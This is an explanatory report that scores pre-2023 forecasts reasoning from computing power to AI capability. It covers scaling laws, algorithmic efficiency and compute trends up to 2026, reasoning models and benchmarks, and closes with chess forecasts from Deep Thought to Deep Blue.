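# How Forecasts That Reasoned from Computing Power to AI Capability, Made Before 2023, Fared Against Outcomes

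## How a forecast gets from computing power to capability, and how to score it

A compute-anchored prediction uses an amount of computation to forecast a machine capability or an end to AI progress. People have made such predictions about chess programs, machines that might match the human brain and, more recently, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text. Engineers can count the arithmetic a machine performs, though not its intelligence, and the price and supply of arithmetic have changed steadily enough for forecasters to project them years ahead. It is harder to predict what abilities a given amount of arithmetic will produce.

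Most of the recent forecasts concern language models, programs that predict the next piece of a text. A language model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by running text through it and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers, used to train it. These totals are so large that people compare them by order of magnitude, meaning a factor of ten, so 10²⁵ FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10²³.

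### From money to effective compute

The first step is to estimate training compute by multiplying spending by price-performance, the number of FLOP one dollar buys. For example, $10 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 10²⁴ FLOP. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on a 2020 forecast, treats the length of the training run as a separate factor, because running the same chips for longer yields more compute.

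Methods also improve, so developers need less training compute to reach a given level of performance. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain since a base year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) illustrates the idea with the amount of arithmetic researchers would have needed to reach 2018 capabilities by scaling up 2012 methods. It estimates that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times over those six years. Raw training compute grew 300,000 times, so better methods account for the remaining factor of 25.

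Efficiency is much harder to measure than spending. Analysts have to infer it from the scores and estimated training compute of past models, and developers often don't disclose the compute figures. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess for recent efficiency growth with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, a very wide range for a rate that forecasters compound over decades.

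Efficiency and compute may also not be separate links. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms, because some improvements help more at larger scale. In the experiments behind that argument, as Epoch AI recounts them, the Transformer (the design behind current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The experiments were tiny, and applying the result to real models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. But if the result holds, a forecaster who gets compute growth wrong will tend to get efficiency wrong in the same direction.

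### Scaling laws

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the model's size, its data and its training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that, in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, loss fell along smooth power laws, in which multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the training compute cut the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. Forecasters could extrapolate this trend because it held over many orders of magnitude with no sign of bending.

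Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute still has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model would be about five times larger and train on only twice the data. Developers largely followed this advice, and for the next two years many of the biggest models trained on about 300 billion tokens each, regardless of their size.

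*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) showed that this balance was wrong. Based on more than 400 trained models, it concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, each by a bit more than three times for a tenfold increase in compute. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, using the same compute budget as an existing model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. The paper acknowledges that this compares only one pair of large models, but Chinchilla also beat Gopher on 58 of 62 tasks in a separate collection.

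Their formula for the loss is short enough to write out:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. More parameters shrink the middle term and more data shrinks the last one, so if a developer increases only the number of parameters, the last term soon becomes the larger of the two.

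Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the training schedule and the small models in the earlier work. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of it to the small models combined with how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They had left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which makes up a large share of a small model and almost none of a big one. When Pearce and Song trained very small models, changing which parameters they counted moved the exponent for model size from 0.49 to 0.74, close to the two published values. Changing the schedule made much less difference. The Chinchilla balance between model size and training data therefore still holds.

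After the correction, the same amount of compute could train a better model. This improvement counts as algorithmic efficiency because it required no extra spending. Anyone who projected capability in 2021 using Kaplan's balance between model size and training data expected too little from each dollar.

With the training recipe held constant, this link has become very reliable. For the family of open models described in Marin's *About Delphi*, the team used small runs to predict the final loss of a 10²³ FLOP run, put the forecast on record in advance, and came within 0.2%. The choice of formula still matters. On the seven largest runs, according to *Meta Models* (2026), the team's forecast was off by an average of 0.018 nats (the unit of loss), while a plain Chinchilla-style formula fitted to the small runs was off by 0.149.

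### From loss to scores, and from scores to work

Few people care about loss itself, so the next step is to use it to predict scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. The relationship between loss and benchmark scores is less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, the score jumped suddenly, varied erratically, or got worse. Even the choice of text for measuring the loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

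Sudden jumps are the hardest case to forecast, because small models score near zero and leave no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) made the tests easier in measured steps, for instance by showing the model part of a worked solution, so that small models could score some points. It then predicted how the largest models would do without help. On three hard benchmarks, ordinary scaling laws had a median error of 21 percentage points, which can be the difference between failing an exam and passing it comfortably. The new method reduced the error to 4.3 points, but it was not available to forecasters before 2023.

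Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish models. A forecaster who predicted a score for a later year may find that nobody reports scores on that benchmark any more.

The last step is useful work, where the evidence is thinner. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do professional tasks with either no help or one of 13 language models. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 6.3% less time on a task. The models' own output improved with compute, but the work people handed in with a model's help did not improve from one generation of models to the next. People seem to have stopped once the result was good enough. Participants used an ordinary chat window with few tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about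 models that carry out a job on their own.

This chain leaves out test-time compute, the computation a model spends on reasoning while it answers. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* links test-time compute to a jump around 2024 in the length of task that models could complete. A forecaster who counted only training compute had no way to account for that gain.

### The shortcut

Because the middle of the chain is so uneven, many forecasters skip it. They guess a compute requirement, meaning the training compute that a capability will need with the methods of a stated year, and ask when effective compute will reach it. The human brain is a popular source for such guesses: if a brain performs so many operations in the course of growing up, perhaps a machine needs about as many to learn as much. The date then follows from arithmetic:

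years to wait = log(requirement ÷ today's effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a more cautious version, Y = F(A × C), in which capability Y is a smooth function F of training compute C times an efficiency multiplier A. In that paper, Y is the length of task a model completes half the time. F can have almost any shape, so forecasters have to estimate it from past data. A forecaster who instead guesses how much compute a capability requires is choosing one point on the curve by intuition, and nobody can check that point until the capability arrives.

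Forecasters can at least update the growth factor along the way, and it strongly affects the forecast date. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reworks a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that put full automation of the economy at 2040. Raising growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, with no other changes, moved that date to late 2034.

### A worked example and the scoring rules

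Suppose a forecaster thinks a machine that can do some job will need 262,144 times the effective compute of today's best model, and expects effective compute to grow 4-fold a year. It actually grows 8-fold a year.

| Years from the start | Expected effective compute (start = 1) | Actual effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 262,144 |
| 9 | 262,144 | |

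The world meets the requirement after six years, but the forecaster expected it to take nine, so the predicted date is three years too late. With a larger requirement that the forecaster expected to take thirty years, the same mistake would make the date ten years too late.

Scoring starts with the forecaster's own claim, comparing the predicted date with the actual date, or the level predicted for a date with the level at that date. Each link then gets an error in orders of magnitude (powers of ten). The links multiply, so their errors in these units add. In the example, effective compute after six years is 64 times what the forecaster expected, an error of 1.8 orders of magnitude. If the forecaster had expected training compute and efficiency each to double every year, but training compute quadrupled every year while efficiency doubled as expected, the whole error comes from training compute.

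In this report, "underestimate" and "overestimate" always refer to AI progress. A forecast was an underestimate if it predicted a capability later, or at a lower level, than actually occurred, and an overestimate if it predicted one sooner or at a higher level. A forecaster who guessed too high a compute requirement therefore underestimated progress.

A forecast can also get the date right by accident. Suppose the job in the example really needed 134,217,728 times the starting compute, 512 times the forecaster's guess. With 8-fold growth a year, the machine still arrives in year nine as forecast, because the forecaster underestimated both the requirement and the total growth by 2.7 orders of magnitude. Such a forecast counts as right for the wrong reason. Real cases are harder to classify, because a forecaster who averages several guesses at the requirement may land near the truth through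 good judgement or because errors at the high and low ends offset each other. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* raises this question about the Bio Anchors forecast but doesn't settle it.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares two sets of forecasts input by input. Outside estimates could already show some of the forecasts to be wrong, such as those for the price of compute, but others ran to 2100 and could not yet be scored. The two sets also used different prices for chips. One forecast the retail price and the other the price that big companies pay, which is two to three times lower. A scorer who overlooked this would mistake the difference in definitions for a forecasting error.

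### Which forecasts count

The comparison covers forecasts made before 1 January 2023 that use an amount of computation to predict a capability or an end to capability progress. The cut-off is a few weeks after the public launch of ChatGPT and leaves almost four years of outcomes to check against. The comparison excludes later work, such as Davidson's 2023 model, and forecasts based on expert opinion or on benchmark trends alone.

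The eight forecasts, or small families of forecasts, examined here are not a random sample. People remember a forecast because it came true in a striking way, because it failed badly, or because its author later became well known. Others made similar calculations that nobody now cites, and some who thought about compute never wrote down a checkable number. We can therefore learn very little about how often this kind of reasoning works from the share of the eight that came out right. The eight are also not independent, because several date from the same few years and draw on the same published trends, so one bad trend estimate can spoil more than one of them. The 2022 tournament behind Hadshar's comparison is least affected by hindsight, because its organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers.

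## What happened to compute, efficiency and capability up to 2026

The evidence on spending and chips is good, but it gets weaker at each step from there to useful work. Most of the input figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of more than 3,500 AI models and estimates the compute used to train many of them.

### Spending, chips and run length

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4-fold to 6-fold), or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute at its release. Compounded over six years, the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of 11.

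Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest of the growth in training compute. An older Epoch AI estimate of 2.4-fold a year covers large models of every kind, including image models, so it is poorly suited to judging a forecast about language models.

Epoch AI estimated from its database of chips that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year, with an interval of 1.25 to 1.47. Its newer figure, based on what the average dollar spent on AI chips bought each quarter, is 1.49-fold a year since 2023. On this measure, price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But hourly prices for renting chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

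Training runs have also become longer, by about 1.4-fold a year across the 38 models in Epoch AI's sample. This can't go on for long, because a developer who starts a run today is stuck with today's chips and methods, while a rival who waits gets better ones and may catch up. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run that starts at time S and has to finish by time T then achieves effective compute proportional to

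e^(gS) × (T − S)

This is largest when the length of the run, T − S, equals 1/g. With methods improving 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4, so the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

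So far the leading companies have been getting the chips. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into a 17-fold rise in computing power. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training and the rest to serving users. In 2024 most of the research and training compute went to experiments. A company that divides its compute this way can keep enlarging its biggest training run for a while by moving chips from other uses.

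There are good reasons to expect this growth to slow. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds about a year to the wait between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. By that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster expected around 2030 on the current trend would instead be ready around 2035. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic also used an estimated 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the rest of the industry for only a few more years.

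By late 2026, growth in the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter had slowed, from about 6-fold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since. But spending on compute was still rising 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### The largest known runs

The totals below are estimates, apart from GPT-3's, which follows from its published size and the amount of text it read.

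| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 1 | 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 70 | Chips used and length of run |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | about 200 | Low-precision estimate |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | about 500 | Comparison with related models |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,600 | Company statements, often vague |

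Training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. That is near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took the equivalent of 246 million hours on an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and cost about $490 million, or roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

Larger runs have almost certainly followed, but nobody outside the companies has firm figures for them. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI gave no total in FLOP. By a rough estimate, a 300-megawatt cluster with about 200,000 H100s could do 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months at 40% of its top speed. That assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is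 less precise than 16-bit and about twice as fast on the same chip, so part of the growth in the count comes from less precise operations. Extending the 5-fold trend from Grok 4 to December 2026 would give nearly 5 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI cautions that it has little data on the closed models released after early 2025, so the last year and a half of the trend is closer to an extrapolation than a measurement.

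Compute estimates for single models also have wide error bars. In Epoch AI's database, a "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 30. For some well-known models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

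That is accurate enough for tracking a trend, but it can make scoring forecasts circular. If an analyst infers a model's compute from its scores, the model can't serve as evidence about how scores depend on compute. The cleanest tests of that link use models whose developers published the details, and these are mostly older or open models.

### How fast methods improved

Epoch AI's central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, with an interval of 2-fold to 6-fold. The best-known derivation is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 published results on two standard text datasets, covering 2012 to 2023, to estimate how the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance changed over time. The compute needed halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year, though the data also fit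 halving times from five to 14 months.

This measures how much compute a model needs to learn to predict text, and other measures give very different results. In 2024 researchers found training techniques, described below, that cut the compute needed for a given score on some tests by roughly 10-fold, which is about two years of progress at the usual rate. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from better chips and lower profit margins, but the hundredfold spread between levels makes a single rate of efficiency growth hard to believe.

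Developers also use large models to write training text for small ones. The small model then looks very efficient because its compute total leaves out the compute spent on the large one, and nobody has settled whether that should count. The experiments behind better methods also use a great deal of compute, which adds to the doubts in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* about whether efficiency is a separate input from compute.

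For scoring forecasts, the size of the uncertainty about efficiency growth matters more than its cause. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 11 million-fold in six years. If efficiency grows 2-fold a year instead, the six-year total is 1 million-fold, and if it grows 6-fold, the total is about 730 million-fold. A forecaster's error on effective compute growth between 2020 and 2026 is therefore uncertain by nearly three orders of magnitude, even if the growth in training compute is known exactly.

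### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first of what people now call reasoning models. Before answering, such a model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, in which it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Each step uses compute, so a hard question may take far more test-time compute than an easy one. Models learn to use these steps well through extra training on problems with checkable answers, where a successful attempt strengthens the behaviour that led to it.

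Developers call this later stage post-training, and the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text, pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million. The saving depends on the benchmark, and the estimate comes from limited data.

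Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to the AI publication Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on tasks such as coding and search. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The 5-fold trend continued during that time only because some developers trained very large models that weren't clearly better than their rivals.

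Capability improved faster even though training compute in the best models was growing slowly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The points have no natural unit, but the two rates can be compared because they use the same index.

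Some of this was a one-off gain. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute 10-fold every four months. At that rate, even if post-training started at 1% of total training compute, it would soon make up most of it. In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that growth in training compute would therefore resume with GPT-6. The 100,000 chips used for GPT-6 Astra are consistent with that prediction but don't confirm it without a FLOP figure.

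Test-time compute remains a separate source of gains, but it makes scores harder to compare because results now depend on how long the model is allowed to work. On a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. The supply of this kind of compute is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that worldwide capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary chip capacity grew 2.6-fold.

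### Tests, task lengths and paid work

Forecasters writing around 2020 mostly had exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU to predict, and these stopped separating the best models within about four years. The benchmarks that replaced them no longer separate the best models either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar puzzle games. There are signs of this ability outside tests. Among mathematics preprints posted in August 2026, 25% acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

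Because models eventually reach top scores on fixed tests, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can handle. Its staff time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was 6.5 hours for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Requiring success 80% of the time gives much shorter lengths, such as 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. The 80% length rose nearly fivefold in eight months, from 38 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 186 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

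The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to the work that many forecasts were about. Agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects on which their work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

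Those numbers fit poorly with the benchmark index. In September, GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1. Two months later, it finished half as many freelance projects as Fable 5.1's successor. A small difference between model versions could explain part of this, but even a perfect forecast of the index would have given little indication of which models could do the work. In November 2026, Epoch AI also tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

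### Revenue and productivity

*An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. No company of this size has grown much faster. The total is slightly inconsistent because OpenAI books only its own share of the price on sales through cloud companies, while Anthropic books the full price.

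Revenue growth has since slowed. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but its quarter-on-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for the two months to the end of November.

AI's effect is hard to find in productivity statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, at the low end of its range for the past two years. You and Bye note that the whole generative AI market, at close to $200 billion a year, is about a thousandth of the world economy. Even if customers gain several times what they pay, the total gain would be hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation. Revenue shows that people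 find the models useful enough to buy, which is far short of the economic transformation some forecasters had in mind.

### Forecasts of human-level AI in late 2026

Some people think AI has already reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that it matches people across most intellectual work. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived". Brockman was vaguer, and expected most people's threshold for AGI to fall around Astra, the model before it or the one after. Both men sell the technology, and neither offered a test for whether AI had reached AGI.

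The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published checkable forecasts in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026. The update's forecasters all now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

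Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If that is right, progress could accelerate, because faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. However, a single estimate is weak support for this argument. OpenAI's researchers are certainly using the tools, since the value of their coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. But the argument needs evidence that this use is increasing their research output.

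Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", also from November 2026, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change, and they see a growing gap between tasks where a machine can check the answer and open-ended ones. Near-perfect mathematics scores and 41.3% on freelance projects fit that description, although the freelance score was 2.5% only 13 months earlier.

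The disagreement affects how to score the older forecasts that are still unresolved. Several of them give dates in the 2030s or later for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If the AI Futures Project is right and the economy responds quickly, those dates will prove too late. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the capability could come years before the economic change, and a forecaster who guessed the compute requirement badly might still have given a reasonable date.

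## Chess and Go: predicting champions from search speed

The forecasts about chess and Go can now all be checked, and a match against a champion has a clear result. The forecasters all reasoned from what we would now call test-time compute, counting how many positions a machine could examine each second while choosing a move. They gave little consideration to training.

### From speed to rating

The chess machines of the 1980s and 1990s chose moves by looking ahead. The program listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on, up to a depth limit. A move by one side is called a ply. An evaluation function then scored each position at that limit, mostly by counting the pieces left on the board. The program worked backwards from these scores to find the move that left it best off against the strongest replies.

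A typical chess position offers about 38 moves, so each extra ply would multiply the work by about 38 if the program examined every move. Alpha-beta pruning abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined, which cuts the factor to about six, roughly the square root of 38.

Playing strength also has a number, the Elo rating, which players gain or lose according to their results. If one player's rating is x points higher than another's, that player should score this share of the points between them:

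share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−x/400))

On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 76%. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle at Bell Labs, measured the value of search depth on this scale by having Belle play a copy of itself that searched one ply less. Searching four plies, Belle took 16 points out of 20 from the three-ply copy, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* reports a steady gain of about 200 points per ply, but smaller gains beyond seven plies in a follow-up experiment. Self-play may also overstate the value of depth against human opponents, who don't share the machine's other weaknesses.

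The best-documented forecast came from the builders of Deep Thought, a machine that began as a graduate project at Carnegie Mellon University and beat a grandmaster in 1988. It examined 750,000 positions per second and played at a level of about 2600. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, described a successor that would examine about a billion. Using their figures of six times the work and 200 points per ply, the calculation is:

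speed-up = 1,000,000,000 ÷ 750,000 ≈ 1,333

extra plies = log 1,333 ÷ log 6 ≈ 4

rating gain = 4 × 200 = 800 points

Adding 800 to 2600 gives 3400, the rating they forecast if the relation held. That was 500 points above world champion Garry Kasparov's record rating and would mean scoring about 95% against him.

### What people predicted

Hsu and colleagues expected speed alone to make the new machine a serious challenger. They thought other planned improvements would enable it to win, "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov conceded that a machine examining a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!" He thought the best players could prepare for a machine and exploit its weaknesses.

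Hans Berliner, who ran a rival chess project at the same university, also doubted that speed would be enough. In 1990, he and his co-authors concluded from self-play experiments that such projections repeatedly overestimated the real gain. They said that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Murray Campbell co-wrote both this paper and the Deep Thought article. Berliner (1990) cited his machine Hitech as evidence for the value of knowledge, since its rating had risen from 2150 to 2413 in five years with no increase in hardware speed.

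The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a later date, forecasting in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that a computer would take the championship by 1998. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said he had worked out how many moves ahead a champion-level machine had to look and when special-purpose computers would be fast enough. He gave this account after the match and included no figures for either step, so it is hard to say how much of the forecast rested on measurement.

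The roboticist Hans Moravec's chart of computer chess ratings, which climb from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, is a fit to known results, because he published it after the match, in *ROBOT* (Moravec 1998). He is often listed with these forecasters because of it. Moravec attributed the climb mainly to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore, and used the result to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. His figures imply about 270 points per tenfold increase in search, compared with 257 under the 1990 rule, though his total also includes gains from better programs.

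### Deep Blue

Hsu, Campbell and others moved to IBM and built the successor, Deep Blue. It lost a match to Kasparov by 4–2 in February 1996, then won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

| | Forecast in 1990 | Deep Blue, May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | 1 billion | 200 million |
| Usual search depth | 14 or 15 plies | 12 plies |
| Rating, US scale | 3400 | about 2960 |
| Date of victory | perhaps 1992 | 1997 |

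The 2960 figure is a rough estimate from only six games. Kasparov was rated about 2900 on the US scale, and Deep Blue's score of 58% implies a lead of about 60 points. Regan also estimated Deep Blue's rating from the quality of its moves, at 2850 plus or minus 190 points. That estimate is on the international scale, where top players' ratings are about 100 points lower than on the US scale.

Part of the shortfall came from the hardware. Deep Blue had 480 custom chips in a 30-node IBM supercomputer, and Hsu, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, put its sustained speed at about a fifth of its potential peak. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999) estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position, and up to 8 trillion instructions a second to match the whole machine.

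The rest of the error came from the 1990 rule that each extra ply of search adds 200 rating points. Deep Blue was 267 times as fast as Deep Thought, so under that rule it should have searched 3.1 plies deeper and gained 620 points, for a rating of about 3220. It gained about 360 points, or 115 per ply, and part of that gain came from much better chess knowledge. The rule also implied that 11 million positions per second would be enough to match Kasparov. Deep Blue needed up to 18 times that, so the rule underestimated the required speed by as much as 1.3 orders of magnitude. The planned machine would still have been fast enough, because it was meant to be about 90 times faster than the rule required.

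Engineering caused most of the five-year delay. Design of the new chip didn't get fully under way until 1992, and the first version arrived in 1995. The forecast overestimated progress on both date and rating.

Kasparov's objection also had some merit. Hsu later conceded that speed alone might not be enough, because grandmasters in a serious match learn from a machine's mistakes and exploit them. After the 1996 defeat, the team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of its time on the evaluation function. They tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books and added new ones to address known weaknesses of computers. Still, Hsu wrote in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that the function probably judged a single position no better than a middling amateur. Speed and chess knowledge both improved between the matches, so we can't tell from the result how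 much each contributed. Regan places the outcome between Berliner's projection and the Deep Thought team's, which seems fair.

Kurzweil's date was right if he meant "by 1998", as The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reported, and one year late if he meant 1998 itself. Some of that accuracy was luck, because the date of the victory depended on how much IBM chose to spend as well as on the steady improvement of hardware. Hsu pointed out that anyone willing to pay could have built a machine more than a hundred times faster than Deep Blue from the same chips.

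The accuracy of Kurzweil's forecast also depends on what counts as beating the champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* notes that one match win does not prove Deep Blue was the stronger player overall, and says the top machine rating passed the top human rating in 2006. By that measure, Kurzweil's forecast was eight years too early.

In 2002 a program called Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik while examining about 2.5 million positions a second, just over 1% of Deep Blue's speed. Kurzweil credited better pruning. Tueschen (2003), in *Ray Kurzweil is incompetent for computer chess*, objected that a paid exhibition proves little about strength. Regan describes a cleaner test, in which a current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster. None of the 1990 calculations had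 a separate term for software gains like these.

### Why extrapolation worked in chess

Chess suited this kind of forecasting unusually well. Researchers could measure the value of extra search depth on machines they already had, and by 1990 those machines were only about 300 Elo points below the champion, so the extrapolation was short. Search speed could grow smoothly because adding chips let a machine examine more positions. The target barely moved, since the best human ratings rise very slowly, and the Elo scale has no maximum score.

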